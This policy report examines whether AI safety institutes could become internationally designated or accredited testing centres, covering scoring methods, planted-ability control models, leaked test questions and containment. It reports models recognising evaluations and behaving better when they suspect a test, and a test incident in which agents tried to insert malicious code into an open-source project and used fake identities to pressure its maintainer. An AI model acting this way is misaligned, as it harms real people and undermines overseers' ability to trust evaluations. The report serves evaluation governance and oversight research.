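Test results depend on how a team scores repeated attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle each time it tries, a team that reports the average will give it 30%. A team that gives it ten attempts and counts the puzzle as solved if any of them succeeds will record a success 97% of the time. The first method suits a company that needs a reliable product, and the second suits a government worried about an attacker who can keep trying. The choice matters in practice, since about half of the Intercode puzzles were solved on some attempts and not on others.

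A grader can be inconsistent or consistently wrong. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical AI tests, describes an experiment in which researchers used the same automated grader to mark the same answers again on another day. Some individual verdicts changed, but the overall conclusions did not. Consistent leniency, like that found in the marking of the Japanese answers, is the bigger danger because repeating the marking would not reveal it.

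The instructions for one Intercode puzzle told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file's real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A team that reads the records may exclude the puzzle, while one that doesn't may count the failures as evidence that the model is weak.

A model's test score can depend heavily on the set-up used. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The higher figure is a better guide to what the model can do when well equipped, while the lower one is fairer for comparing it with other models under the same conditions. A government that received one figure from each of two institutes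 could easily mistake the difference in set-up for a disagreement about the model.

### What could serve as a reference sample

The organiser of a laboratory proficiency test knows what is in the sample and can check results against it. An AI model's abilities are not fully known in advance, so an organiser would need something else to check the institutes' results against. There are three main candidates.

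**A fixed open-weight model** is the easiest to arrange, and the three institutes used one in 2024. Every institute would download the same copy, run the same test and submit its score. The organiser could limit how far a score may differ from a reference score, as the 5% limit does for hospitals' radiation doses. Under a 5% limit, with the American score as the reference, Singapore's first mathematics result would have failed and its corrected result would have passed.

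The organiser could check results only against the score that most teams agreed on, so a mistake they all shared would go unnoticed. An institute could also look up other people's scores for a well-known model and adjust its method until it matched them. Success with an old model would not prove that an institute could bring out the full ability of a new one.

A model with a planted ability would be a closer equivalent of the control samples that the IAEA hides among its inspection swipes. The organiser could train a model to solve a particular kind of code-breaking puzzle only when asked in a certain way, then mix it with ordinary copies. An institute would fail if it missed the ability or reported it in an ordinary copy. This would test elicitation, the skill that matters most when a government wants to know whether a model is dangerous.

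None of the three exercises used a model with a planted ability. The organiser would need staff who could train one and check that it had the ability. The ability would also have to be harmless, because a model that had learned to design weapons would itself be dangerous. An institute that was good at finding planted abilities might still miss one that a model had picked up during ordinary training.

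If all the institutes used a sealed set of questions that no developer had seen, differences in their choice of questions could not explain differences in their scores. But testing a closed model would send the questions to the developer's servers, so the set would stay secret only if the developer agreed not to keep them. Each institute that held a copy would add to the risk of a leak. The set would also not show which institute was right when two scores differed, since nobody would know the model's true ability.

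The open-weight model is the most practical starting point, because it would catch simple mistakes with few resources. It would not be enough for tests of dangerous abilities, where an institute could match everyone else's score and still miss what a model can do. Those tests would justify the extra resources that planted models require.

### Leaked questions and models that recognise a test

Two institutes can also get the same result and both be wrong. The joint exercises drew largely on public benchmarks, and the network has put the prompts from its multilingual exercise in a public repository. This lets anyone repeat the test, but developers may also train new models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. If a future model scores much higher in Telugu, the institutes will need to check whether it is safer or was trained on the prompts. They could compare its score on the old questions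 with its score on new ones of similar difficulty.

The members want evaluations to be repeatable, but the AI Security Institute reported that Canada's institute also wants some test data withheld, partly so that models aren't trained on it. An institute that followed this advice would have to show the questions to a trusted partner for anyone to check its results.

Models that recognise a test cause a similar problem. In the third exercise, an agent had to invent a false identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. It did so, but described the task as an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly. In English, there were at least two such cases among the first agent's 156 tasks and five among the second's. These numbers are small, but they include only cases in which an agent showed its suspicion in writing.

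Unrealistic tools probably let models recognise some tests. For example, a simulated search tool for GitHub, a website where programmers share code, did not accept common search commands that work on the real site. Repeating a test at another institute would not solve this problem, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could mislead both institutes in the same way. Tests need to be more realistic, and connecting an agent to real systems is the simplest but also the most dangerous way to do this.

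### Keeping tests contained

In July 2026, AI agents acted against real people during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute ran seven models through 122 attempts at two simulated corporate networks. The agents took unsanctioned action 19 times, in ten of those attempts. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the institute's technical paper as stating that the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

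The agents had internet access, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as they often do when testers want to see their full ability. An accurate test of a dangerous ability can therefore carry more risk than ordinary use of the same model. The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret.

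Anthropic has described four incidents other than the British case, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The company's model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Telling a model that it is offline is therefore no substitute for checking the connection.

As at Pirbright, the harm or near-harm came from how an institution handled dangerous material, not from inaccurate results. Common containment rules could require somebody outside the testing team to confirm that a system is isolated before each test. They could also require staff to watch high-risk tests live, with the power to stop them, and to warn other institutes and anyone affected when something escapes.

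Rules on internet access would also change the scores. In the third exercise, an automated review found failed attempts to reach the internet in nearly all of the roughly 40 harder Intercode puzzles. In one puzzle that both models failed ten times out of ten, an agent could not download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser. An institute that allowed internet access might therefore get a higher score than one that did not. Testers can reduce this difference by putting every file a task needs inside the closed system before the test.

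## Which bodies could designate AI assessment centres?

No worldwide body designates institutions to test advanced AI models. The closest equivalents are a WHO collaborating centre that works on AI in health and an EU law that requires the European Commission to designate testing centres for Europe. The other candidates have useful members or experience, but their governments would first have to give them the task.

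| Candidate | Members | Who pays | Position on AI centres, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Nearly all governments, but not the United States | Governments' dues and donations | First centre designated in 2025, consortium planned |
| European Commission | 27 EU countries | EU budget | Legal duty to designate testing centres |
| United Nations | 193 countries | Governments' dues and donations | Supports a new network of training centres |
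| OECD | About 40 mostly rich countries | Members' dues and donations | Works with three AI centres |
| AI institutes' network | Ten members | Each member pays its own costs | No procedure for designating anyone |

### WHO and the Delft centre

The Digital Ethics Centre at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands became WHO's first collaborating centre on the governance of AI in health, as RQA (2025), a professional association for research quality, reported in March 2025. So far the centre has brought experts together and drafted advice. On 29 January 2026 it held an online workshop for more than 30 specialists on people's use of chatbots for emotional support, according to WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026). The specialists recommended that governments treat this use as a public health concern and that assessments of AI products cover their effects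 on mental health. One participant said that testing those effects would need independent funding.

WHO also plans a consortium of collaborating centres on AI for health from all six of its regions. Candidate members met in Delft from 17 to 19 March 2026 and agreed on shared priorities and first steps for working together. WHO was still forming the consortium when it reported the meeting.

WHO has the most experience of any candidate in designating centres, but its mandate is limited to health. A WHO centre could reasonably test whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers to a suicidal teenager, but not whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems. The IAEA and FAO are similarly limited, to nuclear technology and to food and farming respectively.

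### The EU's testing structures

Article 84 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to designate "one or more Union AI testing support structures". Their tasks come from a 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the checks that authorities make on products already on sale. Under that regulation, EU testing facilities test products at authorities' request, give advice and develop new methods of analysis. Article 84 also has the AI structures provide independent technical or scientific advice to the Commission, national authorities and the European AI Board. The Board has one representative per member state, according to Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a federal regulator.

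According to Recital 152 of the EU AI Act, Union AI testing support structures are meant to support enforcement and strengthen member states' capacity. A small country's regulator that cannot examine an AI system itself could therefore send it to one of these structures, as a health ministry without a reference laboratory sends a virus sample abroad.

Article 84 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 84*, a copy of the text with its original timetable. The article names no institution and sets no deadline for the first designation, and it is unclear whether the Commission has made one. The 2019 regulation requires that its facilities be accredited, work only for public bodies and be paid for their work. Article 84 includes only the list of tasks from that regulation, so the Commission may have to settle the rest itself.

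Paying centres for tests would remove the main complaint of WHO's centre directors. But the Commission would choose the centres to help enforce its own law. A government in Asia or Africa could use their findings but would have no say in what they tested. The US government, which has told its own AI centre to resist foreign regulation of American technology, might dismiss the findings as part of a case against American companies.

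### The United Nations

The UN created a scientific panel and a political forum on AI in August 2025 and supports a network of training centres, but none of the three tests models.

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for three years from 12 February 2026, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. Members serve in a personal capacity. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". That report came out on 1 July, and the first comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

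The panel may become an important user of test results. Its November brief on building AI capacity, summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, found that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, and that test questions written with native speakers let countries check models for themselves. But the panel would be a poor choice to designate the testers, because it would then be judging evidence from institutions it had picked.

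The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every country. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Officials said beforehand that it would complement existing bodies instead of centralising their work, and that its mandate excluded military uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Excluding military uses could complicate a testing scheme, since tests of hacking ability interest armed forces as much as civilian regulators.

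*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes it harder to agree on anything substantial. In their September summary, the chairs of the first session acknowledged that governments still differ on the "institutional forms of AI governance", which would include any designation scheme.

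The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, started in October 2026. They must seek "common understandings" among governments before a UN review of digital cooperation in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). A UN decision on testing centres before then seems unlikely.

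Governments may also want the UN to put capacity-building before safety. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions before the Geneva session. IT-Online, a South African news site, reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first.

The UN's network, the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, follows the governments' preference. It began in Geneva on 5 July 2026. Zong (2026), in *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building*, counts nearly 30 centres and organisations from 19 countries. Its members plan to share training, computing power, data and models. The Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* reported that the UN's technology envoy had offered to link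 such centres and help them get in-kind contributions from universities, which is close to how WHO pays for things.

Choosing the network's members is more political than choosing WHO's centres. Germany's foreign ministry nominated the country's first member, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, according to the institute's announcement (HIIG, 2026). At WHO, a technical official has to propose a centre after two years of joint work. Neither Zong nor HIIG mentions any check of a member's technical skill. HIIG says the network is still working out its structures and procedures, so it could add such checks later.

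The network also has a political difficulty. Zong says a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai led the planning of the interim secretariat and the drafting of operating rules. Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, instead traces the network to cooperation between Kenya and Saudi institutions, including a Riyadh centre on AI ethics under the auspices of UNESCO. Of the ten members of the AI institutes' network, only Kenya signed the cooperation framework at the launch. Nearly all the institutes with the most testing experience are therefore outside the scheme, and the United States would probably not accept test results from a scheme with a Chinese university at its centre.

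### The OECD

The OECD can adopt decisions that bind its members, and it already works with a kind of designated centre. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that has merged its work with the OECD's, has support centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo. *Network of Centres for International Cooperation in AI*, a page from the Montreal centre, CEIMIA, gives the partnership's size as 44 countries and more than 240 experts. The centres run workshops and pilot projects, some of them sponsored by governments and other organisations, but they do not specialise in testing the most capable models. Inria, the computer science institute that hosts the Paris centre, also belongs to France's AI safety institute, so it already has ties to both the partnership's centres and the network of AI safety institutes.

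A better reason to consider the OECD is its experience with chemicals. Since 1981 its members have had to accept one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and rules on good laboratory practice. National inspectors check the laboratories, and teams from other countries check the inspectors. Several countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, have joined the system. The AI institutes have no comparable legal obligation to recognise one another's work. But chemists had test methods that governments could write into guidelines, whereas the AI institutes have agreed only on general practice.

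*Safer together* lists further advantages of an intergovernmental host such as the OECD or the UN, including legal immunity for the institutes and a budget to which richer countries contribute more. It also warns that developers might find it harder to share models through such an organisation. The OECD's main weakness is that most countries, including China, are not members. The OECD could designate a Kenyan or Indian centre, but Kenya and India would not have a full vote on the rules.

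### The institutes' own network

The members of the AI institutes' network understand testing better than any of the organisations above, and they could agree to designate one another. *Safer together* proposed that a secretariat manage the admission of members and draft terms of reference, among other jobs. Those two tasks are a good part of what WHO's designation staff do.

Without a secretariat or legal status, the network has nobody who could sign an agreement with a centre or take its title away. Its members would also be judging themselves. The British institute would find it hard to refuse a title to the American one while it needed American cooperation to get access to new models. A government outside the network would therefore have little reason to trust the titles.

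### Accreditation

With accreditation, no political body has to choose the centres. A national accreditor, such as UKAS in Britain or DAkkS in Germany, checks whether a laboratory meets a technical standard, usually ISO/IEC 17025. Any laboratory can apply, and the accreditor does not consider whether another one is needed.

The laboratory first lists the tests it wants the certificate to cover. Assessors, at least one of whom knows the kind of test involved, then visit to examine records and equipment and watch staff carry out tests. The laboratory has to show that its methods suit their purpose, that it can estimate the uncertainty in its results, and that neither customers nor managers can put pressure on the people doing the work. It also has to compare its results with those of other laboratories, for example in proficiency tests. If it passes, the accreditor keeps visiting and can suspend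 the certificate. The laboratory pays the fees.

Accreditors also check one another. Under an international arrangement from 2000, accreditors in most large economies recognise each other's certificates as equivalent. China and the United States both take part, so laboratories in Shanghai and Maryland could hold comparable certificates without either government approving those issued in the other country.

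An accreditation certificate covers particular tests. An institute might be accredited to run a given set of hacking puzzles with given software and time limits, but not to judge whether a model is safe. Accreditors also need a sound method to check against, which is a harder problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations which reliably measure what assessors intend are still very hard to build. An accreditor could confirm that a laboratory followed its procedure exactly and still not know whether the procedure brought out the model's full ability.

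Accreditation has had limits in a similar field, the security testing of computer products. Under the Common Criteria agreement, accredited laboratories look for weaknesses in products such as smart cards and firewalls, and around 30 countries recognise the certificates. But since 2014 these countries have generally had to accept one another's results only for the less demanding levels of testing. For deeper attacks, governments have kept their own arrangements or made agreements with smaller groups of countries. Testing for these attacks depends more on the tester's skill, and AI evaluation also depends heavily on it.

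Accreditation can also be a condition of designation, as at the OPCW, where a laboratory must be accredited before it can qualify. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a single American body to accredit AI evaluators and provide funding. It argued that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. This overlooks the government institutes, but it fairly describes much of what the public can read, particularly since the American centre stopped publishing its reports.

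### Licensing evaluators in the United States

Members of the US Congress have proposed a domestic version of designation, in which a government official would license private evaluators, known as "independent verification organisations". The idea comes from Fathom, a group that campaigns for it. On 4 June 2026 members of the House of Representatives released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft*. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported that under the draft the American AI centre would have certified these organisations.

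The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, would instead give the power to designate centres to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework so far.

The bill would apply its verification rules to developers that, over three years, took in more than US$5 billion and spent at least US$10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would publish a redacted version of each report within 30 days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding.

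A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for assessing developers. The bill does not require verifiers to pass a test on a model with known abilities, although the Under Secretary could add that condition. The grounds for losing a licence are much tougher than at WHO. They include using methods that new technology has made obsolete, and approving a developer whose protections turn out to be inadequate, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The first would deal with the main fault of WHO's four-year workplans. The second gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, perhaps including trivial ones.

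Each developer would still pick its own verifier from the licensed ones, and a verifier that wanted to keep its client might be lenient where failure would be hard to prove. There may also be few verifiers to pick from. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* states that no institution, public or private, has evaluated the most advanced models at scale. Britain's institute, which has evaluated more than 30 models, has perhaps come closest. The bill allows for a shortage by starting the developers' obligation only after a verifier with room for a client has been licensed.

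If the bill passed, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire a verifier, and the first report could take another six months. Mandatory reports might therefore not begin until two years or more after the bill became law. If the bill has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

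## Should the AI safety institutes become designated centres?

Designation would suit the institutes' work on training, shared methods and tests in neglected languages. The case is much weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, because a foreign government could not tell from a title like the one WHO gives its centres whether an institute had measured correctly. Hardly anyone has proposed designating the institutes. Think tanks published several plans for the institutes' network just before its first meeting in November 2024, and the three main plans do not mention the designated centres of WHO, the IAEA or FAO.

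### What others have proposed for the network

Of the three plans, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson wrote one for CSIS, with funding from Microsoft. The Future Society set out another in *Safer together*. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) set out the third in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

All three wanted the members to divide up the work. CSIS suggested that the American, British and Singaporean institutes do more of it at first, while newer ones such as Kenya's contribute in narrower ways. The Future Society imagined some institutes concentrating on incidents and others on technical tests. The later *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests, for example, that one institute could study the inner workings of models while another tests whether they help people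 with biological work. A list of such specialities would resemble the terms of reference of WHO's centres, but nobody outside the network would hold the members to it.

The Future Society also favoured mutual recognition of test results. CSIS made a weaker proposal for common definitions and methods, so that governments would measure models on the same scale but each decide for itself how much risk to accept. Allen and Adamson compared this with car safety in the United States, where a government agency crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. But the agency buys its cars from dealers, so manufacturers cannot choose which car is tested, while an AI institute usually has to ask the developer for the model.

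Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested a small secretariat in which the British and American institutes would probably hold permanent seats and one to three other members would take turns. CSIS wanted each member's influence to match its contribution, which would also have put Britain and the United States in charge. Both plans now look worse because the American centre has since changed its name twice, lost two directors in one year and missed the network's third joint exercise.

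The plans differ most on how to admit new members. CSIS would have asked them to show a minimum of expertise before joining. Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed three levels of membership: core members with votes, associates without votes, and observers, which could include companies and individual Chinese institutions. They also saw merit in regional institutes, so that small countries would not each have to build their own. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes one for Africa, with enough computing power to test the most advanced models.

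Little of this has happened, and the network still has no secretariat and no new members. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website, counts 11 jurisdictions with a safety institute or similar body, including India, which is outside the network. Some members have worked together in pairs. South Korea and Singapore jointly tested whether AI agents leak data. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share information on the risks of advanced models and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

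These plans do draw on models from other fields. Adan, Guest and Araujo cite the World Trade Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Writers on AI who cite the IAEA mostly have its inspectors in mind. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) refers to a 2023 catalogue of seven kinds of international AI institution, in which the IAEA is repeatedly the example of enforcement. Chatham House mentions the IAEA alongside the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* treats the institutes' network as an early step towards an agency that would one day inspect data centres.

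Designated centres cannot force a company to comply or settle a scientific dispute for the world, which is probably why people looking for an institution that could do so overlooked them.

### What designation would offer

The main reason to designate the institutes is that they already exist and employ testers. But designation does not make an institute capable, as the European Union's experience shows. The European Commission set up its AI Office to enforce the AI Act and only afterwards gave it the role of the EU's safety institute. *The AI Safety Institute Network* (2024), published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that more than 104 days after its launch the Office still had no head for its AI safety unit. Britain's institute had published a progress report and recruited well-known researchers within 81 days. A rule like WHO's, which requires two years of joint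 work first, would have delayed the Office's designation until it had a record of work.

Designation would also be cheap for the central body, at least at first. A few officials could agree the work plans and read the annual reports, while each host government paid for its own tests. The central body's costs would rise once it began preparing test samples to check the institutes. Some host governments' funding is also less dependable than others'. According to CFG, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years, whereas the American centre depends on Congress for money every year. Designation might help an institute defend its budget, but the central body could not replace funding that a government withdrew.

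Countries outside the ten could join without building a full safety institute. Adan and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI between 2022 and 2025, and rated only two highly independent. Neither was expensive. One, a benchmark from two South African universities, had no outside funding and used the universities' own hardware, some rented computing and volunteers to label the data. The other, a foundation-funded study of speech recognition by Sunbird AI in Uganda, used about 20 hours of processor time. Groups like these could become centres for testing models in African languages now, but testing whether a leading model can attack a power grid is far beyond what they have shown they can do.

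Four of the projects in the same study had African researchers in charge of the design but relied on computing or model access that others controlled, and none got beyond partial independence. Kenya's institute was in a similar position when it wrote fraud tasks that Singapore ran and scored. Designating it to supply tasks and translations would formalise its existing role. To expand that role, the terms of reference would have to include running the models and publishing the results, and somebody would have to pay for the computing. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own.

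Finally, designation might survive a political quarrel better than informal membership does. The American AI centre hosted the network's members in December 2025 and wrote the draft on which they based their guidance, so *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes too far when it argues that the network has weakened since the United States withdrew from joint testing and that its coordinating role is "increasingly nominal". But an informal network does depend heavily on its strongest members' goodwill. A designated centre has an agreement with the international body, and that agreement does not automatically end if the centre's government leaves the body. The American influenza centre apparently kept its role after the United States left WHO.

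That is only one case, and it took place after the same government had ordered the centre to stop all contact with WHO for a time. Designation protects the rest of the network better than it protects a centre whose government has turned hostile, because the other centres keep their own agreements and can carry on if enough of them have the necessary skills.

### The objections

The most serious objection is that no international body has an agreed mandate to designate centres for testing advanced AI in general. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), of 10 November, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Canada signed alongside other countries and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI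 and Mistral. The declaration is a reason to share the work, but it is much harder to agree on who should designate the centres.

Supporters can reply that mandates often start small. The IAEA's first inspection rules, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model inspection agreement came thirteen years after its founding, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation* points out. WHO could designate centres for health chatbots under its existing mandate, and a few willing governments could ask another body to do the same for language tests. This approach works for the easier subjects, but it leaves dangerous abilities until last, and a thirteen-year wait would be very long given how fast AI changes.

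Even without the diplomacy, the speed of model releases is a problem. A company that released four models in seven weeks would, at that rate, release about 120 during a four-year workplan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, by contrast, assumed that big jumps would come only every one to two years, so checking them would be a light burden.

An AI institute's workplan could name an ability to test for, such as breaking into computer networks, and say how the institute will choose new models, without listing the models in advance. WHO's influenza centres hold four-year titles but can test whatever viruses arrive each week, because their terms describe a task and a method without listing strains. But an AI institute's methods would go out of date much faster than the ferret tests used for influenza, so it would need a plan that it could amend every year, as at the IAEA.

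Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. A test that shows how to make a model produce a cyberattack is itself dangerous, and Adan, Guest and Araujo expected companies to be less willing to cooperate if results were widely shared. They divided information by risk. Institutes could freely share their testing software, definitions of an incident and views on which models to test, but might hold back details of a model's design and the best techniques for bringing out its abilities.

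An institute could publish a short verdict and its general method, and show the details only to another institute with the right security clearance. The IAEA works in a similar way, since it does not publish each laboratory's findings on a swipe sample. A country that sees only the verdict cannot check it, but it can ask whether the institute has recently passed a test on a sample with a known answer. The institute can answer without revealing anything secret about the new model. Secrecy is therefore a reason to check the institutes more strictly, and it makes a designation based on reputation less useful.

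Expertise in testing AI models is less concentrated than their development, though some people will object that it still sits in too few countries for an international scheme to mean much. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats only two jurisdictions as places where companies develop the most advanced models. Britain and Singapore are not among them, but both test models well. Access to models is a harder problem. Adan, Guest and Araujo think companies share unreleased models with the American and British governments largely because the companies operate there and those governments can put pressure on them. A designated centre in Chile or Ghana could not put the same pressure on developers. It could test open-weight models freely, but to test other models before release it would need a partner or a condition in the scheme that gives it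 access.

The scheme would also have to cope with rivalry between states. An institute that explains how it brings out a model's hacking ability gives its rivals useful knowledge. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the United States and China as moving apart in July. Relations had improved a little by late September, when *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the two governments were beginning a dialogue on AI. Commercial rivals also find sharing difficult. According to the same newsletter, Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

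Rivals do not have to share everything to join the same scheme. Laboratories in the United States, Russia and China all analyse inspection swipes for the IAEA. Each has to show the agency that its results are correct, without teaching the others how its weapons experts work. For AI safety, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) judges cooperation on protocols and ways of verifying claims to be less difficult than cooperation on evaluations or the software and hardware behind them. Rivals could therefore begin by agreeing how to check an institute, and leave cooperation on the tests themselves until later.

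WHO also designates departments and laboratories, not countries. A network that did the same could more easily include a Chinese university laboratory without admitting the Chinese government, which is roughly what Adan, Guest and Araujo intended for their observers. However, *Domestic frontier AI regulation* expects that an agency would not include China, partly because the United States and its allies fear espionage, and that fear applies to a laboratory as much as to a ministry.

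### Applying WHO's conflict rule to AI

WHO's ban on support from companies with a direct commercial interest covers gifts in kind, and it extends to companies that might only be perceived to have such an interest. An AI developer has a direct commercial interest in tests of its own model, since a good result helps it sell the model and a bad one could delay the release. Read strictly, the rule would bar an institute from accepting free access to the model, free computing credits or staff on loan from the developer, which would end most testing before release.

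To become a designated centre, the British institute would have to stop much of its current work with companies. The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access to their models, including tools they do not offer the public and details of their safeguards. Its Alignment Project, which funds outside research, offers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, according to the UK government. In *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the institute also announced shared data and ideas and joint publications with a company whose models it tests.

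A sensible way to draw the line is to ask whether anyone else could supply the same thing. Only the developer can provide an unreleased model, whereas anyone with money can provide computing power, salaries and travel.

Free access to the model is therefore the exception that is easiest to defend. It resembles a manufacturer handing over a sample for testing, which nobody regards as a gift to the laboratory. The danger is that a developer may withhold its next model from an institute that publishes an awkward finding. A written agreement could reduce this risk if it covered several years and several models and gave every centre designated for that test the same terms. The developer could have a short time to point out trade secrets and dangerous details in a draft, but WHO's rule that the centre alone controls the report and its timing should otherwise stand. The institute should also publish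 a list of what it received. Where the law gives a regulator the right to examine a model, as in the EU, access is no longer a favour, so the exception is unnecessary.

Computing credits are harder to justify. Adan and colleagues treat an evaluator that relies on them as having only partial control of its work, because the provider can withdraw them. An institute that can afford testers can usually afford to run the tests, and it can pay the normal price for a model already on sale. The exception should cover only closed, unreleased models, because these have to run on the developer's servers, which makes the computing part of the access.

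Buying or accepting computing from somebody else does not always solve the problem. WHO's ban also covers affiliates of the company with the interest, and the big cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models or have invested in firms that do. For weaker conflicts, WHO prefers several competing funders. Amazon's credits for the Alignment Project would probably be acceptable if other providers also contributed, since the credits fund research rather than assessments of Amazon's products.

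The ban on seconded staff should stay. An engineer on loan from the developer might know the model better than anyone at the institute, but could also learn the secret questions or grade the model's answers too leniently. The institute can get most of the benefit by sending the engineer written questions and keeping a record of the replies. The ban should not extend to former employees, because excluding them would leave the institutes with few testers. CFG says one of the British institute's strengths is that it hired people with decades of combined experience at leading AI companies. It would be reasonable to require former employees to sell their shares and to keep them off tests of their former employer's models for a couple of years.

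WHO's rule has two gaps that matter more for AI than for health. The British institute says its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is meant both to inform governments about risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. An institute that helps a company fix a safeguard and then tests the fixed version comes uncomfortably close to assessing its own work, even if the company pays it nothing. A separate team or another institute should do the retest.

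The other gap concerns governments. The *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* gives British scientists priority access to the company's newest scientific tools. This benefit goes to the department that owns the institute, not to the institute itself, and WHO's rule would not cover it. Purdue's grants, by contrast, went to the group that wrote the guideline, so a disclosure form could have caught them. FAO's clause against taking instructions from outside authorities comes closer to covering the arrangement, but a ministry can make its wishes clear without giving instructions.

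### A hypothetical test under two schemes

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a developer is about to release a new model, and several governments want to know whether it can break into a company's computer network without human help. The test consists of 50 simulated networks, and the model gets ten attempts at each. At £20 an attempt, the computing costs £10,000. The work takes four testers three weeks, which costs £36,000 at £3,000 per tester per week. One institute can therefore do the whole test for £46,000.

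**(a) Title only.** An international body designates one institute for its reputation and earlier joint work, as WHO does. The institute tests the model and reports that the model broke into two of the 50 networks (4%). The body publishes the finding but cannot check it.

**(b) Proven measurement.** Two institutes run the same test separately. The central body first gives each of them four numbered copies of an open-weight model. It has trained one copy to get past a made-up type of login, which the copy can do only if the tester lets it reason for long enough. Each institute has to identify that copy.

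Suppose the institute from scheme (a) also takes part in scheme (b). It chooses the wrong copy, while the other institute finds the right one. In the real test, the second institute gives the new model better tools and more time, and the model breaks into nine networks, or 18%. A gap that wide would rarely arise by chance. The control sample gives the central body a reason to believe the higher figure, so the body asks the first institute to correct its method and repeat the test. Under scheme (a), governments would have seen only the 4% figure.

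The stricter scheme costs £174,000, nearly four times as much as the single test. The two tests cost £92,000. Preparing the control costs £46,000, which covers twelve weeks of work and £10,000 of computing. Each institute spends a week on the control (£24,000 for both), and two officials spend two weeks comparing the results (£12,000).

| | (a) Title only | (b) Proven measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 weeks | 6 weeks if the control is ready, 9 if one institute has to repeat the test |
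| Cost | £46,000, paid by the institute | £174,000, of which the central body pays £58,000 |
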